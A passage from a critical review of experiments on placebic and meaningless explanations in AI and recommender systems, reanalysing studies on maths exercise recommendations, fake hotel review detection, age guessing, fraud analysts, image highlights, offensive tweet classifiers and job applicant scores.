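A study of school mathematics avoided this problem. In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert tested 37 students aged 13 to 18 on Wiski, a platform with over 1,000 multiple-choice exercises. Unlike the diet app, Wiski had a working recommender. It gives every student and every exercise an Elo score, a type of rating best known from chess. When a student solves an exercise correctly, the student's score rises and the exercise's score falls. The software recommends exercises slightly above the student's level, choosing those that similar students solved in the fewest attempts.

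Ooge and colleagues randomly assigned 12 students to real explanations, 12 to placebo explanations and 13 to none. The real explanation said that the exercise matched the student's level, estimated how many attempts it would take, and showed a chart of how many their peers had needed. The placebo said that Wiski recommended the exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". Unlike the text about the salad, it made no promise about results, so it is a clearer example of an empty reason. Students solved five exercises, saw their version of the explanation after each one, and then answered a questionnaire.

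The questionnaire measured trust in two ways. One was a single statement, "I trust Wiski to recommend me math exercises". The other was an average of three parts: whether the student believed Wiski was competent, well-meaning and honest; whether they would use it again; and whether they thought it gave enough explanation. The table shows p-values comparing the real explanation with each of the other two versions. All come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the real explanation did better.

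| Measure | Real against none | Real against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about Wiski | .038 | .030 |
| Would use it again | .109 | .139 |
| Gives enough explanation | .002 | .041 |
| Average of the three | .014 | .013 |
| Single trust question | .137 | .937 |

Real explanations produced significantly more trust than either alternative when trust was measured by the average, but not when it was measured by the single question. Ooge and colleagues infer that trust has many aspects that one question can't capture, and that students' trust may have depended more on the quality of the exercises than on the explanations.

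Another, simpler reason the average favours real explanations is that a third of it comes from one question about whether Wiski explained its recommendations enough. That question measures whether students noticed the explanation, and someone could answer yes and still distrust the advice. Answers to it correlated only weakly with answers to the single trust question (0.16, against 0.68 for competence). The questions about competence have a similar weakness. One asked whether Wiski took the student's level into account, and students in the real group had read five times that it did.

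The two measures also differ less than they seem to, because the real group tended to score higher on both, though only one result passes the threshold. A randomly chosen student from the real group has a 76% chance of scoring higher on the average than a randomly chosen student from the group without explanations, and a 63% chance of scoring higher on the single question. A 50% chance would mean no difference.

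The .937 in the table is probably a mistake. Taken literally, it means the placebo group trusted Wiski more than the real group did. But on the same question, the placebo group did not differ noticeably from the group without explanations, which scored somewhat below the real group. If the paper reports this comparison in the wrong direction, p is about .07, and the single question gives weak evidence for the real explanation too.

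### No more trust, but more clicks

Students who saw the placebo explanation did not report significantly more trust on any measure than students who saw no explanation. Their median ratings of Wiski's competence and integrity were the lowest of the three groups, though these differences could easily be due to chance.

Ooge and colleagues suggest that small samples, different settings or different measures might explain why their result differs from the diet study's. Sample size is only part of the explanation. With 12 or 13 students per group, a study will usually miss any effect smaller than about one standard deviation, but the effect of presence on the trust question in the diet app was nearly two standard deviations and would probably have shown up here. The missing endorsement is a more likely reason. The students had also tried five exercises by the time they answered, so they could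 judge the recommender by the exercises it gave them, whereas participants in the diet study never found out whether the mother lost weight.

Placebo explanations appear to have raised students' reliance on the recommendations without raising their reported trust. After each exercise, students could take one of three recommended exercises or go back to the full list and choose for themselves. Those who got no explanation accepted fewer recommendations than those who got a real one (p = .007) or a placebo (p = .039).

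This is the study's best evidence that the mere presence of an explanation has an effect, but it is weak. The p-value for the placebo is one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about .08. The effect sizes in the paper also imply groups of 9, 9 and 11 students, so this comparison seems to leave out about eight of the 37. Ooge and colleagues suggest that students without an explanation went back to the list because its labels of easy, average or hard served as a kind of explanation. But the placebo students had as little information and as much reason to look, and they went back less often.

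Their comments show that people can read the same sentence differently. One student complained that Wiski "just says calculated by the algorithm". Another cited the statement that the algorithm had recommended the exercise and wrote, "thus I trust the algorithm". Two students in the group without explanations apparently believed they had received one, and a student in the group with real explanations admitted to not really reading theirs. The average for such a group may combine people who are reassured by an empty reason with others who are annoyed by it.

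### Empty reasons as a way to soothe users

Before these experiments, Weller (2017) feared in *Challenges for Transparency* that a company might "provide an empty explanation as a psychological tool to soothe users". The paper distinguished the audience of an explanation from its beneficiary. A bank customer who learns why an application failed is both, because the explanation helps the customer contest the decision. But when a company explains a decision to make users comfortable enough to keep using its product, the users are the audience and the company is the beneficiary.

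His evidence was the copier experiment, and he gave only the rates for small favours. He had no evidence from software. He also pointed out that avoiding empty explanations would not solve the problem, because a company can choose whichever of many accurate explanations best serves its interests.

Eiband and colleagues cite Weller and *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) as having warned about what the copier result means for explainable AI. But Zerilli and colleagues used the result to make a point about people. They argue that critics hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than human decision-makers, whose real motives are often hidden even from themselves. They consider the reply that committees keep their members honest by making them justify their views, and answer that group members are often swayed by the mere presence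 of a justification, whatever its quality. They cite the copier experiment as an example, but concede that a photocopier queue differs from a high-level public committee.

Their proposal is still relevant to empty explanations. They want algorithms to give the kind of reasons people give each other, such as which factors counted for and against a decision, and they think a full account of how the algorithm works is usually unnecessary. Short reasons in everyday language are easier to use, but they are also easier to imitate with a sentence that gives no information.

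A "dark pattern" is an interface that tricks people into acting against their own interests. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to explanations, noting that demands for openness may conflict with companies' interests. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that companies could combine explanations with psychological data about users to create trust the system has not earned. Both papers argue about what companies could do, and the two app studies make the danger more plausible but don't show that any company has done it.

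### Misleading users by accident

Ehsan and Riedl (2024) argue in *Explainability pitfalls* (*Patterns*) that explanations can mislead people even when nobody intends them to. They class placebic explanations written to create trust as a deceptive practice, and use the term "explainability pitfall" for harm that designers neither intended nor foresaw.

Their example comes from an earlier study in which people watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders and lava. The robots acted identically but commented on their actions differently. One gave reasons in plain language, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how useful each action would be. Q-values don't show why one action is better than another, and viewers did not know what the numbers meant.

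The researchers had included the numbers as a baseline and had not meant them to impress anyone, but viewers took them as a sign of intelligence. People with a background in AI associated the numbers with logical thinking and expected to be able to use them later, even though they could not make sense of them. People without that background thought a robot with such an incomprehensible language must be clever.

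This effect differs from that of a circular sentence like "because the algorithm calculated it", which is uninformative and easy to follow. The numbers did contain information, though viewers couldn't decode it, and they were impressive partly because they were hard to follow. The study had no robot without commentary, so it can't show how much trust the numbers added. It supports Ehsan and Riedl's claim that good intentions don't guarantee good results, and it shows that a control condition can have effects of its own.

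As a remedy, they recommend explanations that make users stop and think, such as by asking how the robot would act under different conditions. They base this partly on Langer's view that people accept explanations without conscious attention when nothing requires them to make an effort. If an empty reason works because of an endorsement attached to it, as may have happened in the diet app, getting people to read more carefully could make it more effective.

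The line between a pitfall and a dark pattern depends on intent, which users can't see. Eiband and colleagues suggested a use that sounds harmless, which is to show new users placebic explanations until an app has enough data to give real ones. Ooge and colleagues advise against this because it might make a platform seem less honest. Their evidence is the placebo group's low median integrity score, but it did not differ significantly from the score without explanations (p = .143), so the question is open. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that poor explanations can also create distrust, leading people to reject outputs that would have helped them.

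### The placebic baseline since 2019

The most lasting proposal from the diet study is the placebic baseline, which lets researchers check whether an explanation's content has any effect. Eiband and colleagues' experiment shows that researchers must write the placebic text carefully for this to work. It should match the real explanation in length, promises, statements of certainty and everything else except the information about how the system works. Researchers who also want to measure the effect of giving any explanation at all need a group that sees the same promises without a reason.

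Ooge and colleagues used the baseline and recommended it to others, but noted that few studies included it. They valued it partly because it showed how closely participants read, and were encouraged that most of their students noticed the placebo was meaningless. Others have since used placebic or similar controls, including Shymanski and colleagues in their much larger three-group 2025 study, but the practice is far from standard.

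*Investigation on Practical Effects of the Explanation in a K-12 Math Recommender* (2022) reports an experiment in which 281 students at a Japanese high school used a quiz recommender with or without explanations of each quiz's difficulty and expected benefit. Those who saw explanations clicked on more recommendations. The experiment had over seven times as many participants as the Wiski study, but no placebic group. Since even an empty sentence seems to have increased uptake on Wiski, the higher click rate in Japan doesn't show that students used the information about difficulty or benefit.

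Researchers concerned about the pitfalls of explanations don't routinely include the baseline either. In *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, Anik and Bunt (2026) urge designers to anticipate how explanations might mislead. They draw on their own study, in which 32 people read short or detailed descriptions of the data used to train an AI system. The detailed versions raised trust and perceived understanding, and people preferred them despite the extra effort. Anik and Bunt caution that such readers may feel they understand more than they do. Their study compared explanations only with one another, so it can't separate the effect of the extra facts from that of the extra text. A version padded to look detailed, but with no added facts, would have helped.

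## Randomly highlighted words in a test of fake hotel reviews

The diet and mathematics apps displayed uninformative explanations as sentences and were tested on groups of 10 to 13 people. Lai and Tan's 2019 experiment used highlighted words instead, with 80 people per group, and measured reliance, not reported trust.

Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The 1,600 reviews covered 20 hotels in Chicago. Half came from TripAdvisor, and crowd workers had written the fake half for an earlier study. Lai and Tan trained a classifier on 80% of the reviews and kept the remaining 320 for the experiment. The classifier labeled 87% of those 320 correctly. People who saw only the review were right 51.1% of the time, which is close to chance. Decades of research on detecting lies had found similar accuracy.

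### True and random shading

The classifier is linear, so it labels a review by adding up the weights of its words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "my" counts 0.9 towards fake, "luxury" 0.4 towards fake and "floor" 0.7 towards genuine. A review containing only those three words scores 0.6 towards fake, so the classifier labels it fake.

The true heatmap shaded the ten words with the largest weights, whether they counted towards a verdict of fake or genuine. In the invented example, "my" would be darkest, followed by "floor" and then "luxury". A participant who saw "floor" shaded in a review marked as fake could not tell that the word had counted against that verdict, so even the true heatmap was only a partial explanation.

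The random version shaded words chosen by chance but kept the same layout, including a scale running from "Least Important" to "Most Important".

Random shading is easy to spot when readers know which words should matter, but few people know what gives away a fake hotel review. One participant noticed that a fake practice review contained many highlighted uses of "my". A true heatmap that shades "my" may look as arbitrary as a random one. This may partly explain why random highlights raised reliance here, while meaningless highlights lowered trust in some other experiments.

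### How often people followed the machine

Lai and Tan recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person practised on three reviews, learning the right answer after each, and then judged 20 more. They earned five cents per review and another two cents for each correct answer. Each person saw only one version of the display. Five people judged each review in each version, for a total of 1,600 judgements per version.

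The table shows how accurate people were and how often they followed the machine. All figures are percentages.

| Display | People's accuracy | All predictions followed | Correct predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1 | – | – | – |
| Prediction | 61.9 | 64.4 | 65.1 | 60.0 |
| Prediction and random heatmap | 69.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 | 65.9 |
| Prediction and true heatmap | 72.5 | 78.7 | 79.4 | 74.1 |
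| Prediction and stated accuracy of 87% | 74.6 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 69.8 |

Highlighting random words raised reliance from 64.4% to 73.4%, so the presence of highlights added 9.0 percentage points. True highlights raised it by another 5.3 points, which is the effect of their content. The presence of highlights therefore accounts for a little under two thirds of the total gain.

These percentages include some agreement by coincidence, since someone who ignored the machine and guessed would still match it about half the time. If people either adopted the prediction or guessed at random, they adopted it in about 29% of cases when it was shown alone, 47% with random shading and 57% with true shading. By this rough estimate, random shading increased the machine's influence by more than half.

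Lai and Tan report p < .001 for both effects and conclude that people got something from the true heatmap beyond a "placebo effect". Their p-values match a test that treats all 1,600 judgements in a group as independent. But each person made 20 judgements, and someone inclined to trust machines will probably follow most of the predictions they see. If two judgements by the same person had a correlation of 0.1, p would be about .001 for the effect of presence and .04 for the effect of content. With a correlation of 0.2, the values would be about .01 and .11. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of presence, although random shading probably still worked less well than true shading.

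### More reliance made people more accurate

Random shading raised people's accuracy from 61.9% to 69.3%, even though it contained no information about the reviews. Of every 100 of the algorithm's predictions, 87 were right and 13 were wrong. With random shading, people followed about eight more of the right predictions and one more of the wrong ones, so they got about seven more answers right.

Almost anything that increased reliance on the machine would have had this result. Participants working alone scored close to chance, while the machine was right 87% of the time, so anyone who followed every prediction would have scored well above the average of any group. The experiment therefore can't show that random highlights do harm. A test of harm would need a machine that is no better than the people using it, or one that fails on cases they could have got right themselves.

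An exit survey asked participants whether the hints had influenced their decisions. In the random-heatmap group, those who said yes were significantly more accurate than those who said no. The hints included the machine's prediction, so people who were influenced by them did well even though the shading was meaningless.

People who saw random shading still followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, 74.5% against 65.9% (p = .015). The other groups differed in the same direction, but among them the difference was significant only for the group told that the machine was 87% accurate. The gap was 8.6 points with random shading, 5.1 with the prediction alone and 5.3 with true shading. Only about 200 judgements per group concerned wrong predictions, so differences of three or four points between these gaps could easily be chance and don't show that random shading helped people spot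 errors.

Compared with showing the prediction alone, adding the true heatmap raised reliance on correct predictions by 14.3 points and on wrong ones by 14.1. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes Lai and Tan's results as an indiscriminate increase in trust, which is almost exactly right for the true heatmap. The paper suggests that when a machine is much better than people at a task, an explanation may work by displaying the machine's superior ability. That would explain why the heatmap's content made people follow the machine more without helping them judge when to.

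The corresponding increases for random shading were 9.4 and 5.9 points. The 5.9-point rise in accepted errors is only slightly larger than its standard error, so it may be due to chance. The evidence that highlighting led people to accept more mistakes is stronger for the true heatmap than for the random one.

### Any stated accuracy raised reliance

Lai and Tan also tried replacing the heatmap with a sentence about the machine's accuracy. Some groups read the true figure of 87%, and others read that the machine was right about 70%, 60% or 50% of the time. The predictions did not change. For the two lowest figures, they also tested a version that restated the percentage as a frequency, such as "which means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times".

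| Stated accuracy | Predictions followed, percentage only | Predictions followed, with "out of 10" wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | – |
| 50% | 74.5% | 66.8% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 74.3% |
| 70% | 78.6% | – |
| 87% | 79.6% | – |

The 50% accuracy figure increased reliance by 10.1 points, about as much as random shading did. With only two possible answers, a machine that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, and a reader who understood this would have ignored it. Adding "5 out of 10" reduced the increase to 2.4 points, which was not significant (p = .157).

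Lai and Tan take this as a sign that frequencies are easier to understand than percentages, as earlier research on numeracy had found. But the same wording made much less difference at 60%, where reliance fell only from 76.9% to 74.3%. Perhaps "5 out of 10" helped because it reminds people of a coin toss, while "6 out of 10" still seems accurate enough to follow. In this task, following it would have made sense, because people who are right 51% of the time should follow a machine they believe is right 60% of the time. Only the 50% result therefore shows a clear error of judgement.

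The statement about 50% accuracy is not a placebic explanation, because it gives no reason for any prediction and contains information that should have discouraged people from trusting the machine. Lai and Tan group it with the random heatmap because both suggest that extra detail raises trust even when the detail doesn't justify that trust. Alternatively, some readers may have taken 50% as a respectable score for a hard task, or a stated accuracy may have made the machine seem more carefully tested.

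The increases in this experiment also all depend on comparison with the same 80 people, who saw the prediction alone. If that group happened to be unusually sceptical, every addition would look more persuasive than it was. The result for the group that read "5 out of 10" makes this somewhat less likely, because its 66.8% was nearly as low. A second group with the prediction alone would have shown whether the first was unusual.

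### Guessing ages from photographs

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a similar test with images and found no such effect. Their 1,058 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces, with or without a guess from a neural network. Some also saw one of three heatmaps of the photograph. The true heatmap usually marked the eyes and the lines on the face. The second came from a faulty network that had learned to use the background. The random one put blobs of colour around the edge, away from the face. The network's guesses were the same in every case.

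Chu and colleagues measured reliance as the distance in years between a person's guess and the network's. None of the three heatmaps changed reliance significantly, and none made people significantly more accurate than seeing the network's guess alone did. Participants with no help were off by 10.0 years on average. Those who saw only the network's guess were off by 8.4, compared with 8.0 with the true heatmap and 8.7 with the random one.

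Many people seem to have noticed that the heatmaps were poor but still went along with the network's predictions. One participant in the random group wrote that the network did a poor job of recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". People rated how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, giving the random heatmaps an average of 4.7 out of 7 and the true ones 5.4.

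The null result doesn't establish that random heatmaps have no effect. Each group had about 83 people making ten guesses each, enough to detect a difference of one year in most cases. But based on the confidence interval, random heatmaps could still have pushed people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the network's, about 40% of the usual distance.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain why only one found an effect. People can see for themselves whether 35 is a sensible guess for the age of a face, so they have less need for other signs that the machine is competent. They were also much closer to the machine in skill at guessing ages than at spotting fake reviews. On the photographs in the original test set, the network beat earlier human guesses only 46.9% of the time.

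The comparison groups also differed. In the groups discussed here, Chu and colleagues described the network's performance to everyone who saw its guesses, with or without a heatmap. Lai and Tan gave their comparison group no such description. In their experiment, a sentence about accuracy raised reliance as much as a heatmap did. If people need only one sign that a machine is competent, the participants guessing ages already had one, and a heatmap would have added little. Lai and Tan never combined a heatmap with a stated accuracy, so this idea can't be tested with their data.

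*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of experiments with image heatmaps, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the features of the explanations had surprisingly little impact.

### Professional fraud analysts

People who do a task for a living have more reason to read an explanation critically. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of three professional fraud analysts on real transactions from an online retailer. A model gives each transaction a risk score, and the analysts review those with middling scores. They can approve a transaction, reject it or pass it to a senior colleague.

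The real explanations listed the six features that had most affected the score, according to one of three common methods. One control listed six randomly chosen features. Another listed features with no plausible connection to fraud, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of an internet address. The analysts judged 500 transactions with each display. The main measure was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

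| Display | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and risk score | 8.9% | 51 |
| With real explanations (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 |

The risk score made the analysts faster, but no kind of explanation significantly reduced the losses. Explanations using random or irrelevant features did about as well as real ones, mainly because the real ones didn't help. In the copier experiment, by contrast, an empty reason and a real one both seemed to work.

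The analysts' self-reports followed a different pattern. They reported more confidence in their decisions with real explanations than with meaningless ones, which left their confidence about the same as with the score alone. They also rated the quality of the available information lower with meaningless explanations than with none, even though they had the same data and score. They could evidently tell that something was wrong with these explanations, but this didn't make them pass more cases to a senior colleague.

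The share of frauds the analysts caught varied more. They caught 49% with the score alone, between 38% and 41% with real explanations, 39% with random features and 30% with irrelevant ones. Each display had only about 75 fraudulent transactions. The analysts also worked through the displays in a fixed order, with the meaningless explanations last, so they may have become more willing to approve transactions as the experiment went on. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts also got better at ignoring explanations over time, which would hide any effect the meaningless ones might have had on a newcomer.

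The experiment also provides no reliance figure to compare with Lai and Tan's, because the model produced a score rather than a verdict that analysts could accept or reject. Results from three analysts are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. Still, they give reason to doubt that the nine-point rise among crowd workers would carry over to experts who have their own methods and plenty of other information.

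### Highlighting in newer systems

Researchers have since applied highlighting to the output of language models, but they have not always included a random version. In *HoT* (2025), people checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions in which the model had highlighted the supporting facts. They took about 47 seconds on average, compared with 62 for unhighlighted answers, and tended to believe more often that the answer was right. Given Lai and Tan's result, it is hard to know whether the highlights led readers to the relevant facts or the coloured text made the answers look better supported. Testing a group with the same amount of highlighting in random places could have separated these explanations.

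*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) returned to fake reviews and asked people what they thought of different explanations. Most disliked word highlighting and strongly preferred a written account of why a review looked fake. They wanted fewer highlighted words, with notes on why each one mattered. Lai and Tan had also suggested adding written reasons to the highlights. But highlighting may still influence people who dislike it, since the fraud analysts' opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to their decisions.

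## Meaningless highlights that lowered trust

When people judged hotel reviews, random highlighting made them follow a machine more often. But in one experiment published in 2019, meaningless highlights made a classifier seem less accurate than it did without highlights, and in another published that year, they made a classifier seem less trustworthy. In both of these experiments, people could easily judge the machine's answers themselves.

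### Boxes drawn on cats and dogs

Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed 60 university students pictures of cats and dogs with labels that supposedly came from a classifier but were actually chosen by the researchers. The researchers also drew the highlights by hand, as transparent red boxes. Meaningful highlights covered the features people use to tell the animals apart, such as eyes, ears, snout and paws. Meaningless ones mostly covered the background or a nondescript patch of fur. Fourteen people rated the highlights beforehand, and the researchers revised or dropped any highlight if fewer than 80% of its ratings matched the intended category.

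Each student used a system that was right either 95% or 70% of the time and showed meaningful highlights, meaningless highlights or none. This made six groups of about ten. The students indicated whether they agreed with the label on each of 40 pictures. Those who saw highlights also rated how well the highlighted area explained the system's answer.

Nourani and colleagues then measured perceived accuracy in two ways. First, the students looked at 50 new pictures, with no labels or highlights, and predicted whether the system would get each one right. A student who expected 40 correct answers was implicitly rating its accuracy at 80%. Afterwards, the students estimated its accuracy directly, as a percentage.

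Students who saw meaningless highlights thought the system was less accurate than students who saw none did, both in their predictions (p < .001) and in their direct estimates (p < .05). Their predictions were also lower than those of students who saw meaningful highlights (p < .01). The type of highlight explained about 29% of the variation in the gap between predicted and observed accuracy, and 13% when accuracy was estimated directly. The drop was similar for the 95% and 70% accurate systems, but the groups were so small that the study could have detected only a large difference between the two drops.

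Meaningful highlights didn't make the system seem more accurate than no highlights did. The mere presence of highlights therefore lowered perceived accuracy, and meaningful content raised it by about the same amount. In the copying machine study, by contrast, an empty reason for a small favour worked nearly as well as a real one.

### Was the lower estimate a mistake?

Nourani and colleagues call the lower figures underestimates because the students had just seen the system be right more often than that. But the predictions were about new pictures. A student who sees a classifier highlight trees and grass has good reason to expect it to do worse on pictures with other backgrounds, just as a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow would. The lower predictions may therefore reflect a sensible inference from the highlights, though nobody can check them because no real system existed.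 The direct estimate is harder to defend this way if students thought it was about the 40 pictures they had already seen.

The researchers point out that a meaningless highlight is not necessarily false. A real classifier might rely on a patch of grass, and a highlight showing this would be faithful to the model, however odd it looked.

Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not measure trust. Nourani and colleagues assumed that people who think a system is more accurate will generally trust it more. They also conclude that understanding how a system works matters more for trust than its track record, which goes beyond their results. They analysed only the gap between perceived and observed accuracy, so they did not compare the influence of the highlights with that of the track record.

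The rating task may have increased the effect. Students in the highlight groups had to grade the boxes 40 times, so they could hardly overlook a bad one, whereas people at the copying machine didn't have to grade the reason they heard. Repeating the experiment without the ratings would show whether people who only glance at meaningless highlights also trust the system less.

### Highlighted words in offensive tweets

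Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, used real classifiers and measured trust. Their participants played the administrator of a company's social media accounts and used a classifier to help them look for offensive tweets. The best classifier was right 97% of the time, the middle one 76% and the worst 3%. The researchers made the worst one by training the best one on swapped labels, so that it nearly always gave the wrong answer.

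Some participants saw four highlighted words in each tweet, in red if the classifier had labelled the tweet offensive and in green if not. The words had either influenced the classifier or been picked at random. The researchers also gave each classifier only the four highlighted words. When the words were influential, the classifier gave the same label as for the whole tweet 97% to 100% of the time. When they were random, the labels matched 64% to 74% of the time on the tweets used in the study. Guessing would give about 50%, so the random highlights often included an informative word.

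The paper grew out of a master's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making* (Papenmeier, 2019). The thesis modelled the three kinds of display on the copier experiment and called the random highlights "placebic". Papenmeier expected both kinds of highlight to raise trust about equally.

After exclusions, 286 people remained, with 30 to 38 in each of the nine groups. They first judged 15 tweets alone. They then saw the same 15 tweets, described as "very similar" ones, with the classifier's labels added. Finally, they filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire. The table shows the average scores (higher means more trust) and the two effects calculated from them.

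| Classifier's accuracy | No highlights | Random | Faithful | Effect of presence | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.68 | −0.32 | 0.00 |
| 76% | 2.63 | 2.21 | 2.63 | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| 3% | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.92 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

Neither kind of highlight raised reported trust in any of the classifiers. Random highlights lowered trust most for the best and middle classifiers, and these drops are substantial given that individual scores had a standard deviation of about half a point. A t-test on the averages gives a p of about .01 for the best classifier and .001 for the middle one. The researchers set a threshold of about .006 because they were making many comparisons, so the evidence that random highlights reduce trust is solid for the middle classifier and borderline for the best one.

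The classifier's accuracy mattered more than the highlights. Every version of the best classifier scored higher than every version of the middle one, if only just, and every version of the middle one scored higher than every version of the worst.

### Why faithful highlights helped only one classifier

With the best classifier, faithful highlights lowered trust as much as random ones, so inaccurate highlights can't fully explain the drop. Papenmeier suggests that any highlight could disappoint people here. About 44% of those who used this classifier never saw it make a mistake, so they could find fault only with the highlights. The words most statistically informative to a neural network aren't always the ones a person would choose. The exact tie between faithful and random highlights is partly luck, since the data would also fit a true difference of about 0.2 points either way.

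With the middle classifier, only the random highlights reduced trust. This classifier made three or four mistakes in each set of 15 tweets, and Papenmeier and colleagues think this made people more watchful, though they did not measure attention. They think faithful highlights at least gave people a clue to why the classifier was wrong, whereas random ones added nonsense to the mistakes.

The highlights themselves may also have contributed. The random highlights shown to participants were less informative for the middle classifier, which recovered its original label from them 64% of the time, than for the best one, which did so 74% of the time. The researchers also used different methods to find the influential words for the two classifiers. The contrast between faithful and random highlights was therefore sharper for the middle classifier, for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

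Random highlights also made people feel they understood the middle classifier less. On a five-point scale, perceived understanding averaged 2.9 with random highlights, 3.7 with none and 3.8 with faithful ones. In contrast, most readers of the placebic text in the diet app felt they understood the algorithm. Readers can find little to disagree with in a vague sentence about an algorithm, but they can easily see that "the" is an odd word to highlight in an insulting tweet.

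People's answers about how well they understand a system may partly reflect their general opinion of it. The worst classifier was just as predictable as the best one, because anyone could reverse its answers. But without highlights, people rated its predictability 2.1 and the best one's 3.2.

### Changes of mind

People judged each tweet twice, so Papenmeier and colleagues could also see when the classifier changed someone's mind. They counted a switch from a correct answer to the classifier's wrong one as trust, and a switch from the classifier's wrong answer to the correct one as mistrust.

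People showed the most mistrust towards the middle classifier with random highlights. When they and the classifier gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned it in 19% of cases, compared with 9% when they saw faithful highlights and 5% when they saw none. In the thesis, the figures are 13%, 10% and 4%, and the random group still has the highest rate of all nine groups. People in that group also abandoned correct answers that the machine agreed with in about 5% of cases, compared with 1% in the other two groups with the same classifier. Their mistrust was not a sign of better judgement, because they seem to have become more willing to contradict the machine whether it was right or wrong.

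For the best classifier, the two measures appear to conflict. People reported the most trust when it had no highlights, but they were most likely to adopt its mistakes when it had faithful ones. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people were mindless, in Langer's sense, while labelling tweets and became attentive when they filled in the questionnaire. Such an explanation isn't needed, because the counts in the thesis are so small that the difference in adoption could be due to chance. In the faithful group, 14 people had a chance to adopt one of the classifier's mistakes, and 4 did. Without highlights, 1 of 23 did, and with random highlights, 2 of 17. Fisher's exact test gives a p of .06 for the difference between faithful highlights and none.

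There were many more cases in which people misjudged a tweet that the machine got right, and so could accept a correction. With each of the two better classifiers, they accepted the correct label in 19% of these cases when they saw random highlights, and in 26% to 33% when they saw faithful highlights or none. The thesis gives slightly different figures, but the rates are again lowest with random highlights. The researchers did not count these changes as trust, and some people may have corrected a slip without the machine's help. Still, the pattern fits the questionnaire answers better than it fits the idea that random highlights made people more compliant without their noticing.

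### False reasons for job applicants' scores

People do not always notice an error, even when they can check for it. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) had 218 people rate how well six job applicants suited a post as an insurance and finance clerk. Participants read each applicant's CV and saw an algorithm's suitability score. Three scores were accurate, as judged by graduate students in a pilot study. The other three were 40 percentage points too low, so an applicant who deserved 60% got 20%.

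Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had raised or lowered the score. When the score was too low, the researchers made the bars too low as well. One chart showed an applicant's final grade counting strongly against them, although the CV showed that the grade was above average. Hunsicker and colleagues expected participants to notice the mismatch between the chart and the CV and reject the score.

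Participants noticed the wrong scores to some extent. On five-point scales, they rated the wrong scores as more unexpected than the accurate ones (3.36 vs. 2.74) and trusted the algorithm less after seeing them (2.53 vs. 2.97). Their own ratings differed from the accurate scores by 15 points on average and from the wrong scores by 27, whereas a perfect judge's ratings would have differed from the wrong scores by 40.

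How unexpected participants found a score statistically explained the entire effect of accuracy on trust. Hunsicker and colleagues infer that errors lower trust by violating expectations. But participants answered the questions about expectations and trust one after the other, and the researchers did not vary expectations separately from accuracy. The data would look much the same if distrust made people call a score unexpected.

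The charts did not reduce trust or make the wrong scores seem more unexpected. They made people feel they understood the algorithm better (3.04 against 2.58) and kept their ratings closer to the wrong scores (p = .003), with no such effect for the accurate ones. The effect on ratings comes from an exploratory analysis and is small, as the charts explain about 3% of the variation in how far people moved from the wrong scores. The paper gives p < .001 for the difference between accurate and wrong scores, but the reported F statistic of 7.40 corresponds to about .007.

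Hunsicker and colleagues suggest that having an explanation mattered more than what it contained. Their experiment can't establish this because no group saw a placebic (uninformative) explanation. The charts were false, but each gave specific reasons for a low score. Someone who believed a chart showing that an applicant's English was poor would rate the applicant lower because of the chart's content. Showing another group charts with unlabelled bars would have measured how much of the effect came from simply having an explanation.

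Reported trust stayed the same here while behaviour changed. Hunsicker and colleagues cite the 2022 follow-up to the tweet experiment, *It's complicated*, as further evidence that trust and behaviour do not always go together.

### How these tasks differ from judging hotel reviews

People can see what is in a picture and can usually tell which word in a tweet is offensive, but few know which words give away a fake hotel review. This difference is the most plausible reason why meaningless highlights lowered opinions of the classifier in two experiments and raised reliance in another, but none of these studies tested it directly. The closest evidence comes from Nourani and colleagues, whose students rated the meaningless boxes much lower than the meaningful ones (p < .001). This confirms that people noticed the bad highlights, which went with lower estimates of accuracy, but the researchers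 did not compare this with a task in which bad highlights are hard to spot. Papenmeier and colleagues did not ask participants whether the highlighted words looked wrong.

In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, however, people who rated explanations of hate-speech labels could not reliably tell faithful ones from unfaithful ones. When the label was wrong, their trust was still 96% to 98% of its level for correct labels. Carton, Mei and Resnick, in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, likewise found that such explanations did not help people catch a model's errors. People may see that a highlighted "the" is absurd and still miss subtler faults. Even when they notice a poor highlight, they may not act on it, as seems to have happened in the age-guessing experiment.

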